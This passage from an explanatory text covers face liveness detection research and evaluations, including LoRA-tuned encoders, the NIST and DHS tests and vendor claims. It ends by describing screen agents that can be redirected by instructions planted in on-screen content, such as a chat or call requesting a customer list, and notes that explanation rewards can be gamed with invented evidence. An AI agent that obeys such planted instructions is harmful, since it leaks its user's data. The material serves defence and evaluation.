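With τ at 0.01, a typical value, similarities of 0.27 for the live class and 0.25 for the fake class give an 88 per cent probability that the face is live. Text descriptions such as "printed photograph" cover what the examples in a class have in common, so they may steer the model away from details of one printer.

FoundPAD, from 2025, keeps CLIP's image encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers) and drops the language. It adapts the encoder with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

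adapted weights = W + (α ÷ r) × A × B

A and B are thin matrices whose shared dimension is r, and α sets the size of the correction. If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it holds about a million weights, while A and B together hold 16,384 when r is 8. Training so few weights makes it harder, at least in principle, for the model to memorise a small dataset.

### How much of a general-purpose model to use

Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, compared five ways of using such models. The researchers, all at Idiap, took 16 multimodal models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download, and 30 image encoders. They ran everything on the four collections. The approaches need increasing access to the inside of the model:

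- Ask the model. A prompt describes the task and requests a score from 0 (definitely an attack) to 1 (definitely genuine).
- Use the answer-token scores. Before a language model answers, it gives a score to every possible next word or fragment. The researchers asked a yes-or-no question, took the scores for 15 spellings of "yes" and 25 of "no", and trained a small network on those 40 numbers.
- Fine-tune the multimodal model. They applied LoRA to the language part of InternVL3-8B, using 55,534 questions and answers generated from the OULU-NPU labels, such as whether an attack used paper or a display. Another 87,636 questions covered faces in general. They called the result PADLLM.
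- Train a classifier on a frozen encoder. They discarded the language part, left the encoder unchanged and trained only the final layer.
- Fine-tune the encoder. They applied LoRA to the encoder and trained the final layer with it.

For each of the last two approaches and for the answer-token scores, the team trained on one collection at a time, set the threshold on a separate part of that collection and tested on all four. That gives 16 combinations, four tested on the training collection and twelve on a different one. The table shows the average error (ACER) of the best model for each approach.

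| Approach | Best model | Same collection | Other collections | All 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | InternVL3-8B | 31.3 | 33.4 | 32.9 |
| Answer-token scores | InternVL3-8B | 16.2 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| Classifier on a frozen encoder | InternViT-6B | 1.6 | 32.0 | 24.4 |
| Fine-tuned multimodal model | PADLLM | 13.6 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Encoder from LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.4 | 19.8 | 14.9 |

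Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the small open models perform poorly when simply asked. Using the answer-token scores halves InternVL3-8B's error on the collection the small network was trained on but slightly increases it on others, because the network learns patterns specific to its training collection.

The study's separate table for prompted models puts InternVL3-8B at 31.3 per cent rather than 32.9, with LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B narrowly ahead at 31.1. The two InternVL3-8B figures differ because of the thresholds, which are the only thing that can change between two runs on the same images when a model has no training collection. The separate table averages four results, each using the collection's own threshold. The 32.9 also includes the twelve cases where the threshold came from a different collection. On CASIA-FASD, for example, InternVL3-8B errs 9.2 per cent of the time with CASIA-FASD's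 own threshold and 18.9 per cent with the one from MSU-MFSD.

The same effect appears in PADLLM, a single model with four possible thresholds. Its error on Replay-Attack is 26.6 per cent with the threshold from Replay-Attack and 37.1 per cent with the one from OULU-NPU, so a badly placed threshold alone adds more than ten points of error.

This also makes the last two rows of the table hard to compare. The encoder was trained separately on each of the four collections, but PADLLM was trained on attacks only from OULU-NPU. Three of PADLLM's twelve results on "other collections" are tests on OULU-NPU with a threshold from elsewhere, and they are among its best. It is fairer to compare the models when each is trained on OULU-NPU alone and tested on the three remaining collections with OULU-NPU's threshold. PADLLM then averages 22.6 per cent and the LLaVA-NeXT encoder 28.5. The smallest CLIP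 encoder in the study, ViT-B/32, averages 12.1, although it ranked fourth overall among the fine-tuned encoders.

Each row reports the model that did best on the test images, and with 30 encoders to choose from, the best result is partly luck. The drop from 32.9 to 14.9 therefore shows the general direction better than the size of each step. The median fine-tuned encoder averages 26.7 per cent, worse than the best frozen one, and the median frozen encoder averages 34.6. Fine-tuning clearly helps, but a team that picks one encoder in advance should expect a result nearer the median.

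It is difficult to choose a good encoder in advance. InternViT-6B was the best frozen encoder but ranked 26th of 30 after fine-tuning, while LLaVA-NeXT's encoder rose from 14th to first. Larger encoders did somewhat better when frozen, but size had almost no relation to error after fine-tuning.

Purpose-built systems also do worse on collections they were not trained on. In the Idiap tests, DeepPixBiS had an error of 3.4 per cent on its own collection and 43.1 per cent on others. The best version of FLIP had errors of 0.7 and 22.9 per cent, and only five of the 30 fine-tuned encoders beat its overall average of 17.3 per cent. Training with language may help a little, since the version of FLIP trained without it had an error of 28.1 per cent on other collections, compared with 25.8 per cent for the version that added text.

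FoundPAD and the Idiap team both applied LoRA to the same two parts of each layer in CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, but FoundPAD had an error of 34.7 per cent on other collections and the Idiap version 19.8 per cent. If two nearly identical methods can differ by 15 points, details such as the training schedule may matter as much as the choice of method, and small gaps between methods mean little.

Encoders are faster to run and fine-tune than full multimodal models. Using InternVL3-8B on a fast data-centre chip, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds per image for the encoder alone and 515 for the whole model. Fine-tuning took 46 minutes for the encoder and nine hours for the full model. Using the full model in a ticket gate or phone would need a strong reason, such as a reviewer who wants to ask it questions.

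### What the model learned instead

The best fine-tuned encoder has an error rate (ACER) of 0.4 per cent on the collection it was trained on and an average of 19.8 per cent on others, but the error varies widely between collections. After training on MSU-MFSD, the LLaVA-NeXT encoder has an error of 1.3 per cent on OULU-NPU but 47.3 per cent on Replay-Attack. It generalises best after training on Replay-Attack, which has the oldest equipment, with errors between 2.4 and 8.3 per cent on the other three collections. InternViT-6B, also trained on Replay-Attack, has an error of exactly 50.0 per cent on each of the other three. A model that classifies every image the same way gets this result, and ACER does not show whether it accepted every attack or rejected every genuine user. DeepPixBiS made no errors on Replay-Attack after training there, but its error on CASIA-FASD was 61.3 per cent, which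 is worse than chance.

The researchers attribute the gap to "dataset-specific acquisition conditions", meaning the cameras, lighting and attack equipment of each collection, though they did not test this directly. Differences in image resolution could contribute. A face that fills half the height of a Replay-Attack frame is 120 pixels tall, and enlarging it to 224 pixels makes it soft, while a face in a high-resolution phone image is shrunk to that size and looks sharp. In the phone images, softness may be a good sign of recapture, since printing and re-photographing a face blurs it. A model that learned this rule would reject genuine people on Replay-Attack's old webcam. It would need to recognize blur that the camera does not explain, but training data from one camera gives it no way to distinguish that from blur the camera causes.

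The shrinking can also erase the printed dots and fine screen patterns that would reveal a picture on any camera. The model then has to rely on coarser clues such as colour, contrast and softness, which depend more on the equipment.

A prompted model's failures need a different explanation. InternVL3-8B was not trained on CASIA-FASD or Replay-Attack for this task, yet its error is 9.2 per cent on the first and 47.3 per cent on the second. It may do well on CASIA-FASD because a general model can recognise creases and cut-out eyes, whereas a small tablet image seen through a poor webcam gives it little to describe. The Idiap team also raises the possibility that general-purpose models saw some of these public images during their original training.

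The Idiap study ran the same experiments on face morphs, which blend two people's faces into one photograph so that both can use the same passport. On morphs, the best fine-tuned encoder had an error of only 4.9 per cent on other collections. The researchers suggest that general models pick up traces of morphing more easily, but they also point out that the collections share much of the same morphing software. The shared software may be the more important reason, because what a model learns about a tool still applies to other collections made with it.

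A team can check whether its model relies on the background by blacking out the face and scoring only what is left, much as Harraq's test on background pixels did for supposed pulse detectors. It can also add the blur and compression of a poor camera to genuine images to see whether a lack of sharpness alone triggers a rejection. If it does, the BPCER will jump even though every person in the images is present.

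### What helps

The most obvious remedy is more varied training data. In *FAS-R1*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained methods on two collections at a time and tested them on the third. The three collections, WMCA, PADISI-Face and SiW-Mv2, differ from the four above and include harder attacks such as masks. They report the half total error rate (HTER), which, like ACER, averages the two kinds of error.

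| Method | What it adds to a plain classifier | Same collections | New: PADISI-Face | New: SiW-Mv2 | New: WMCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Nothing | 2.3 | 50.0 | 49.2 | 29.8 |
| IADG | Domain generalisation | Not given | 27.0 | 42.8 | 26.3 |
| FAS-Aug | Training images altered by simulated physical effects | Not given | 7.3 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| FAS-R1 | A multimodal model that explains its verdict | 1.2 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

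Even with two training collections instead of one, the plain classifier did no better than chance on two of the three tests. Simulating many capture conditions helped far more than training the network to ignore which collection an image came from. This fits the idea that a network must be trained on both genuine faces and attacks with softness, glare and odd colours before it stops using those features as shortcuts. The comparison cannot prove this, because the methods also differ in size and design.

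Test results on the collections used for training overstate how well every method performs. Wang and colleagues merged the collections and split them at random by image, so the same person, and perhaps the same recording session, can appear in both the training and the test images. The results on new collections do not have this flaw.

FAS-R1 includes a training step meant to handle camera differences. In the second stage of training, the model answers questions about clean images and about copies with altered brightness, contrast, noise and compression, and it earns the same reward for the same correct answer. Adding this step reduced the error on the familiar collections only from 3.98 to 3.77 per cent. Giving extra weight to the types of attack the model kept getting wrong then reduced it to 1.17 per cent. Neither figure measures how much the altered copies help on a new camera, which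 is their purpose.

Resetting the threshold takes less work. An operator with a new phone model can record genuine sessions on it, without making any fakes, and choose the threshold that rejects, say, 2 per cent of them. By the Rule of 30, measuring a rate that low takes about 1,500 sessions, ideally from nearly as many people. This sets the BPCER on the new camera, but the APCER at that threshold is still unknown, so somebody has to make attacks and measure it. PADLLM's ten-point swing suggests that resetting the threshold could be worthwhile, but it cannot help a model that gives prints and people the same scores.

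If a team compares 30 encoders on the new camera and keeps the best, the winning error rate is too optimistic because the camera was used to choose the encoder. With four sources of images, a team could train on two, choose the encoder on a third and test on the fourth only once. It should also report BPCER separately from the APCER for each species, because ACER hides the balance between them.

Testing on a new collection shows how large the problem is but not what causes it, because the camera, room, printer and people all change at once. With OULU-NPU, a team can change one of these at a time. If error rises with a new phone but not with a new printer, the remedy is to train on images from more phones. The Idiap team judged single frames, although the four collections it used contain videos. Blinking and movement might transfer between cameras better than texture does, but the team's results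 don't test this.

### Asking a frontier model

*SHIELD* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use large commercial models to judge whether a face is real. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini on prints, replays, rigid masks and paper masks from WMCA, using colour, infrared and depth images. Some questions asked whether a single image showed a real face, and others asked which of four images did. The four-image format is easier in one important respect, because the model can compare the images and exactly one is real, whereas a door lock has to judge a single face that may be fake.

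The wording of the prompt mattered, as it does when asking how many people are in a room, because a photograph of a real person is arguably an image of a real face. Shi and colleagues tried several descriptions and found that contrasting a "real face" with a "spoof face" worked best. They also had the models describe attributes before deciding, including the sense of depth, gloss and reflections, and any visible phone screen or paper edge. They concluded that the models had substantial potential and that the attribute questions made the verdicts more robust.

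Their few-shot questions first showed the model an example of a genuine face. In principle, this can show a model what an ordinary image from that camera looks like, which is the information it lacks in a cross-dataset test. Idiap researchers later tried the approach with ChatGPT. *Beyond Generation* (2026), which tested models on the related problem of spotting AI-generated faces, suggests that the benefit depends on the model. When a real image was provided for comparison, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 3.0 for GPT-4o, but Google's Gemini models did worse.

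The 16 models in the Idiap study are small, so their 32.9 per cent does not show how well the best commercial models can do. Wang and colleagues prompted three such models from late 2025 without training them for the task. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 6.8 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 28.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 30.7 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro, a general model not trained for this task, came close to the specialist FAS-R1's error rate of 5.3 to 6.4 per cent on collections FAS-R1 had not seen. For a buyer with a new camera, that comparison is more relevant than FAS-R1's 1.2 per cent error rate on familiar collections. No published test on face attacks seems to cover the frontier models released since then.

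A prompted model can also fail at strict thresholds, which an average error conceals. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) reviews detectors for forged identity documents and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected 2.94 per cent of genuine documents at its default threshold. When the threshold was strict enough to let through at most 5 per cent of attacks, the model rejected every genuine document. More than 5 per cent of attacks must therefore have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring genuine document. Models that answer with round numbers such as 0.9 or 1 are prone to this because they give many images identical scores. Before relying on such a model for security, an operator should check its BPCER at the APCER the operator needs.

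### Whether the explanations match the evidence

An ordinary classifier returns a number, and a multimodal model can add a reason, such as glare across the forehead or a paper edge by the ear. This would help a reviewer decide whether to reject someone's application, provided that the reason is true and contributed to the verdict. But the glare may not be there, or it may be there and have had no effect on the model's "attack" verdict.

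Current training methods mostly reward explanations for sounding right. In FAS-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the correct label and wrote the example explanations, and GPT-5 checked that they agreed with the label. In the later stage, half of the reward on classification questions depended on the answer and 40 per cent on whether GPT-5 judged the explanation consistent with that answer. A model can pass the consistency check by naming a detail that usually accompanies prints, even if it is not visible in the image. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise earlier systems for short, repetitive explanations with little connection to the image. *UniShield* (2026) similarly criticises free-form explanations and proposes tying them to a structured body of knowledge about attacks.

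The quality scores are weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro rated FAS-R1's answers and explanations at 4.79 and 4.70 out of 5, but the criteria included whether the answer was correct, so the scores partly repeat the accuracy result. Claude had also misclassified more than a quarter of the faces itself, so its judgment of subtle visual evidence is doubtful. The explanations can also be hard to check. In the paper's showcase example, the caption calls the image a replay and the text calls it a print, so a reader cannot tell what was supposed to have caused the reflection that the model cites.

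Human ratings are better. In *MS-MFAD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners rated the model's evidence 4.57 out of 5 for reliability. This shows that the practitioners found the evidence credible, but not that the model used it. The Idiap team measured only PADLLM's decisions and warned that its descriptions might be invented.

One of FAS-R1's checks is more objective, because the model has to draw a box around the fake part of the image. Its box overlapped the human-drawn region by at least half in 94.7 per cent of cases, compared with 89.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and 43.0 for GPT-5.2. This tests whether the model can locate the fake part, but when the whole face is fake, the correct box is the face itself, which any face detector could find. The informative cases are partial attacks, such as a covering over the eyes.

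A direct way to test a model's explanation is to change the evidence it is based on and check whether the verdict changes. If the explanation is that glare shows the face is on a screen, the tester can paint out the glare and run the model again. If the model relies on glare, the probability of an attack should fall. Adding similar glare to a genuine face should raise it. If neither change affects the score, the model did not rely on the glare, and the explanation would have made a reviewer more confident than the evidence justified.

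## Reading independent tests of face systems

Few buyers can inspect a commercial face check to see what it relies on, so most depend on results from an outside laboratory. How to read those results depends first on where the laboratory got its images.

### Stored images, volunteers and real customers

A technology test runs every algorithm on the same stored images. It is cheap and exactly repeatable, which makes it the best way to rank many products. But as Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, the images may lack the poor light and clumsy handling of real use. This kind of test also cannot assess active PAD, which requires the person to respond to a request, such as turning their head.

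A scenario test brings volunteers into a laboratory that imitates real use. The staff know who is showing their own face and who is holding up a mask, so they can measure both error rates. They can also see when people fail to follow the instructions. The test costs more, and nobody can repeat it exactly.

An operational test measures a live service with its own customers. Nearly all of them are honest, so the share the software rejects is close to the BPCER. The APCER is much harder to measure because attacks that succeed look like ordinary customers in the records. If 100,000 sessions include 100 attacks and the software stops 90, the operator cannot count the other ten. To measure the APCER, it would have to hire people to attack its own service. Howard and colleagues mention a 2024 operational study by the Center for Identification Technology Research, which focused on differences between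 demographic groups.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), the largest public technology test, evaluated 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones that NIST had never released. The attacks fell into nine types. NIST named only those that several developers could detect, and withheld the rest to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks.

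The table shows the attacks people use to impersonate somebody else. Every figure is an APCER with the threshold set so that the algorithm rejects 1 per cent of genuine images. The last column gives results for the second of two algorithms that ID R&D submitted.

| Attack type | Images | Best algorithm for that type | ID R&D's second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and replays, edges and hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0 per cent (four algorithms) | 0 per cent |
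| Prints and replays, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Flexible silicone masks | 207 | 0 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Type 7, not named | 4,573 | 1.2 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Type 1, not named | 1,119 | 7 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Type 4, not named | 619 | 13 per cent | 42 per cent |

The best results in the third column come from several companies, so no buyer could have bought one product that achieved all six. ID R&D's algorithm was the best on prints and replays, but at the same threshold it let through 42 per cent of two other types of attack.

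Zooming in made detection harder for every algorithm. One from Alice Biometrics stopped all the ordinary prints and replays but fell out of the top ten once the edges and hands were out of view, so it must have let through about 6 per cent or more. Some of these products had evidently learned to rely on the frame or the fingers.

NIST also ran a separate evasion task, which tested whether algorithms could detect people who only want to avoid recognition. The 27 algorithms that took part generally did worse than on impersonation, even with the same images. CyberLink's second algorithm missed 13 per cent of type 4 attacks in the impersonation task and 63 per cent in the evasion task. A vendor's score on one task is therefore a poor guide to its score on the other. The evasion task counted surgical masks as attacks, and two algorithms detected every one. A phone that treated masks as attacks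 would lock out honest users who wore them in cold weather, so a buyer should check that the laboratory's definition of an attack matches the service's own rules.

Video helped some algorithms but not others. NIST had 79 videos of impersonation attacks, each with a still image from the same session. With the threshold set to miss at most 1 per cent of attacks, an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs rejected 19 per cent of genuine stills and 2 per cent of genuine videos. For one from HyperVerge, the rates were 100 per cent and 7 per cent. Since 1 per cent of 79 is less than one attack, the software had to stop all 79, and a single convincing fake can push the threshold high enough to reject everybody. The HyperVerge result may depend on one or two pictures.

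Combining algorithms gave a more consistent gain. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores that four of the more accurate algorithms gave each image, and the total beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion. This makes sense because the products fail on different attacks. CyberLink's second algorithm was the best on types 4 and 7, where ID R&D's did badly, but it was not among the ten best on plain prints. The test probably overstates the gain a little, because NIST chose the four algorithms using results from the same test. A buyer would also have to pay for four products.

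These results describe software submitted to NIST in January and February 2023. NIST seems not to have published a newer edition, and its programme page schedules continuing submissions for face matching, morph detection, image quality and age estimation, but not for PAD. The test also left out active PAD, special sensors and injection attacks. Its images came from a fixed camera pointed at one cooperative person with a neutral expression, which are very different conditions from those of a selfie taken on a bus.

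### The Homeland Security demonstration and rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since run tests with volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory near Washington. The first, a demonstration in 2024, covered 21 systems, 15 of them passive, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. ID R&D's *IDLive® Face* reports that it included 600 genuine tests and 1,200 attacks on three phones. Facephi, a Spanish vendor that took part, describes three classes of attack: class A uses printed photographs and pictures on a screen, class B uses paper masks and replayed videos, and class C covers sophisticated attacks that need special equipment and a lot of money.

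Biometric Update reported that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system got 88 per cent of the class A attacks wrong, although the median was 2 per cent. DHS wanted systems to reject fewer than 3 per cent of honest users, but no active system met that goal. The active systems' rejection rates for honest users (BPCERs) ran from 3.5 to 58.6 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

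DHS followed this in 2025 with the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which had 645 volunteers, and published the results in 2026 with code names in place of the vendors' names. It set a minimum standard, the threshold, and a stricter goal for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* counts how many systems met them:

| | 6 active systems | 12 passive systems |
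|---|---|---|
| Met the APCER threshold or goal | 3 | 1 |
| Met the BPCER threshold or goal | 2 | 8 |

Most of the passive systems let honest people through but also let through too many attackers. The exception was PAD-P 9, from the American company Paravision, with an APCER of 1.7 per cent and a BPCER below 0.5 per cent. Paravision's product chief told Biometric Update that the idea of passive PAD as the weaker option was "simply no longer the case". That holds for his own product, but only one in twelve passive systems met the security threshold, compared with half of the active systems.

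The two halves of the rally were also different kinds of test. The active systems handled volunteers from start to finish, while the passive systems judged images that staff had already collected. The passive half is therefore closer to a technology test on fresh images. It left out taking the picture, which a passive product in a real app would also have to do.

Two active systems show how much a result can depend on where DHS set its limit. PAD-A 5, from the French company IDEMIA Public Security, let through 3.3 per cent of attacks and rejected 4.8 per cent of honest users, within the 5 per cent limit for rejections. PAD-A 2, from Identy.io, let no attack through but rejected about 6 per cent of honest users. Even if all 645 volunteers tried both systems, the margin of error would be nearly 2 percentage points either way, so IDEMIA's pass and Identy.io's miss on this measure could easily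 be due to chance. The difference in attacks accepted matters more to a bank than the difference in honest users rejected.

The cost of each error decides which of the three is best. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account, 1,000 of them are attackers, and everybody tries once:

| System | Honest applicants rejected | Attackers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (PAD-P 9) | Fewer than 500 | 17 |
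| IDEMIA (PAD-A 5) | About 4,750 | 33 |
| Identy.io (PAD-A 2) | About 5,900 | 0 |

On these figures Paravision's system beats IDEMIA's on both counts. Identy.io's system would prevent 17 more frauds than Paravision's but make about 5,400 more rejections, so it is the better choice only if a fraud costs more than about 320 times as much as a rejection. That may well be true for a bank opening accounts with credit attached. Identy.io's true rate may also be above zero. If the laboratory made 1,200 attacks on its system, as in the earlier demonstration, by the Rule of 3 the true rate could be up to 0.25 per cent, or two or three attackers in this example.

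DHS is now running a second rally, which adds deepfake detection and uses harder datasets, according to Singal (2026) in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

### Light, phones and automatic capture

The demonstration tested passive systems only on well-lit images that staff had helped to take. With DHS funding, Howard and colleagues studied how passive systems perform without that help. In September 2024 they had 634 paid volunteers photograph themselves on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, and ran the images through passive PAD systems from nine commercial vendors. Each vendor had set its own threshold beforehand, aiming to reject 1 per cent of honest users.

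The volunteers took pictures in up to three conditions. In office light (600 to 650 lux) and in low light (0 to 20 lux, from darkness to a dim room), a staff member guided them and asked for another picture if the first was poor. In the automatic condition, they followed instructions on the screen, and an app took the picture once it found a face of the right size in the middle of the frame. About half of the volunteers did the first two conditions, and all did the third.

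The table gives each system's BPCER on its worst phone, the figure that Howard and colleagues compared with the 3 per cent benchmark.

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 44 | 24 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| D | 0 | 21 | 7 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| F | 5 | 39 | 50 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Systems below 3 per cent | 7 of 9 (78 per cent) | 4 of 9 (44 per cent) | 1 of 9 (11 per cent) |

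System C shows most clearly the risk of testing in only one setting or on only one phone. It made no errors in an office, but in the dark it rejected 66 per cent of people on the iPhone, 38 per cent on the Pixel and 4 per cent on the Galaxy. A vendor that tested it only on the Galaxy would have underestimated the problem.

To estimate the general effect of light, Howard and colleagues fitted a model to all the error counts. It works with odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, and takes their logarithm:

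log odds of an error = −4.27 + (system) + (phone) + 1.40 in low light, or + 0.70 with automatic capture

Low light adds 1.40 to the logarithm of the odds of a wrong rejection, which multiplies the odds by e^1.40, or about 4. Automatic capture adds 0.70, which multiplies them by e^0.70, or about 2. The −4.27 corresponds to a typical system that wrongly rejects 1.4 per cent of people in office light. Low light alone raises that to 5.4 per cent, and automatic capture alone raises it to 2.8 per cent.

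Multiplying the odds of an error by four multiplies the error rate by almost four when errors are rare, but by less when they are common. For example, a system that rejects 20 per cent of people in office light has rejection odds of 0.25. If low light multiplied those odds by four, they would rise to 1, which is a rejection rate of 50 per cent, or two and a half times the original rate.

The fourfold figure is an average that fits few of the nine systems. The model gives each system and phone its own starting point but assumes that darkness multiplies the odds of error by the same amount for all of them. G barely changed in the dark, C did much worse, and B made fewer errors than in the light on two of its three phones. The estimated doubling for automatic capture may be partly due to the lamps, because the light in that condition was also warmer and came more from the front. The choice of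 vendor and phone seems to matter about as much as the light. In the model, the BPCER rises from 0.3 per cent for a vendor one standard deviation below the typical one to 6.3 per cent for a vendor one standard deviation above, and the same range for phones takes it from 0.5 to 3.9 per cent.

The study included no attacks, so it cannot show which system is best. Software that accepted every image, including every poster, would have scored zero in all 27 cells. System G may be excellent or just lenient. A buyer should want to know which, because seven of the eight passive systems that met the BPCER mark in the rally missed the mark for attacks. Howard and colleagues expect poor robustness to weaken security as well. An operator whose customers complain about rejections in the evening will be tempted to loosen the threshold, which would then apply to attackers all day.

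### Why research papers report different numbers

Research scores can look better or worse than these results, depending on the test. Models tested on the same public collection they were trained on often err less than 1 per cent of the time, better than nearly everything in the DHS tests. On a new collection, the best fine-tuned encoder in the Idiap study erred 19.8 per cent of the time on average, while the best algorithms in NIST's tests made almost no errors on prints and replays they had never seen.

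Part of the gap comes from the threshold. NIST set each algorithm's threshold after seeing its scores, so that exactly 1 per cent of the genuine test images failed. Operators cannot do that, because they must set the threshold before they have their customers' scores. Howard and colleagues made the vendors choose their thresholds in advance, and system B, which had a target of 1 per cent, rejected between 25 and 44 per cent of people in good light, depending on the phone. The Idiap researchers' models were at the same disadvantage, because their thresholds came from other collections.

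The images also differ. The Idiap models were tested on images from an old webcam after training on a single small collection. Commercial developers probably train on far more faces and phones than any public collection has, and NIST's stills were at least 640 × 480 pixels. Each developer could also enter two algorithms, and a table of winners from 82 entries shows only the best results. The typical entry was much worse, and Ngan and colleagues write that only a small percentage showed notable detection ability.

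A commercial product's score on a public image collection means little because, as Howard and colleagues point out, the developer may have trained on those images and a buyer has no way to find out.

### Checking a vendor's claim

Several companies can claim to have won the same test. After the 2024 demonstration, ID R&D advertised that it had stopped every attack, and Facephi advertised a BPCER below 0.2 per cent. Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* claimed the lowest "combined error rate", with a BPCER of 0.3 per cent and an APCER of 3.3 per cent. All three claims can be true because each company chose the measure on which it did best. Paravision's measure gives the two errors equal weight. ID R&D missed the 3 per cent BPCER benchmark on only one phone, the iPhone 14. A buyer should ask for both error rates at the same threshold, on the phone where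 the system did worst.

When a company reports results for only one class of attack, its system may have done worse on the others. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* relays the company Aware's statement that its passive system blocked all class C attacks in the rally, which are the expensive ones. But Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER threshold, so Aware's must have missed it, and the attacks that got through must have been from classes A and B, which include photographs and paper masks.

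A system can also rank well and still accept many attacks. Incode announced that it had the second-lowest APCER of the passive systems in the rally. Paravision says that the next-best passive system let through eight times as many attacks as its own did. If both are right, the second-place system accepted about 14 per cent of attacks.

The meaning of a pass depends on the threshold. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) correctly announced that it "met 100% of all performance thresholds", but its BPCER of 4.8 per cent would have failed the demonstration's benchmark a year earlier. According to Paravision, public letters from the testing laboratory iBeta confirm only that a product passed. Paravision adds that a product must block every attack to pass, but is often allowed to reject up to 15 per cent of genuine users. Paravision competes in this market, but its own results also show the limits of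 a laboratory pass. Its software made no errors of either kind in iBeta's Level 2 test, then let through 3.3 per cent of attacks in the demonstration and 1.7 per cent in the rally.

How a test counts non-responses can change its rejection rate several times over. Suppose 1,000 honest people try a system, which rejects 20 and gives no answer for 80. A vendor that counts only the answers can report 20 out of 920, or 2.2 per cent. NIST, like Howard and colleagues, counts non-responses as rejections, which gives 100 out of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

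Averages over phones can also mislead. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) gives a BPCER of 3.4 per cent on Android, but the system went a point over the limit on iPhones. An operator whose customers mostly use iPhones should plan for the higher figure. The cheapest way to find out how light and phones affect the product is to have staff try it at home in the evening, on whatever phones they own. If 100 people try it and none are rejected, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about 3 per cent on the rejection rate. A trial like this can't measure attacks, so the operator still needs a laboratory for those.

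Finding the right row in a results table takes care. "PAD-P9" was ID R&D's code name in the demonstration and Paravision's in the rally, so a search for it turns up two unrelated products. Vendors with bad results have no reason to reveal their codes, so the systems identified in press releases are mostly ones that did well at something. Singal reports that DHS plans to name the vendors in its third rally.

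## Agents that act on screens containing pictures of people

A screen agent receives an image drawn by other software, so everyone in it is depicted, whereas face checks and street cameras record what is in front of a lens. The agent has to determine whether a face is in an advertisement, a recording or a live call, whether an image is part of the content or the interface, and whether anyone on the screen is allowed to give it instructions.

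Suppose an office worker asks an agent to book a train ticket. The screen shows the rail company's website, an advertisement picturing a woman, a chat window with the profile photograph of the worker's manager, and a video call. The agent can ignore the woman in the advertisement. The manager's message may contain the travel dates, which the agent should read, but it may also ask for a copy of the customer list. The face on the call could be the manager, a recording of her or a deepfake.

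An agent should take instructions only from its user and the company that set it up, and treat everything on the screen as information. A manager on a video call therefore can't direct the agent, even if she is genuine and the call is live. Instructions shown with a picture of the user don't count either, since anyone can put such a picture on a web page. Identity matters once the user delegates authority, for example by telling the agent to do whatever the manager asks in the chat.

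### Where a screenshot loses its sources

The computer knows where each part of that screen came from until the agent's software takes a screenshot:

1. Each program draws its own window. The browser draws the rail company's page, including an advertisement that it fetched from another company's server, and the call software draws the video.
2. The operating system stacks the windows into one image. It still knows which program owns each rectangle.
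3. The agent's software takes the screenshot. At 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, this is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, and none of them records which program or server supplied it.
4. The model turns the numbers into an internal description, such as a woman beside the words "half-price fares" and a face in a small window.
5. The model chooses an action, such as clicking "Continue", and the software converts it into a position on the screen.

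After the screenshot, the model can only infer where a region came from by how it looks. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting planted instructions, writes the process as a single function:

action = π(p, h, x)

Here π is the model, p is the instructions from the user and the developer, h is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, and x is the current screenshot. Only p has authority, but the model processes all three together, and words in x can look just like words in p. A page can still influence the agent after the agent has left it, because h includes earlier screenshots.

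Unlike a printed poster, a copy on a screen can be perfect. If a web page contains a picture of a call window that matches the real one pixel for pixel, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1, and the screenshot gives no evidence about whether the agent is looking at the real window or the picture.

Some agents receive other inputs besides pixels. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the accessibility tree (a text description of buttons and labels, originally for screen readers) and the output of any tools the agent uses. Both give the agent more evidence, but attackers can plant instructions in them.

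### Experiments with planted content

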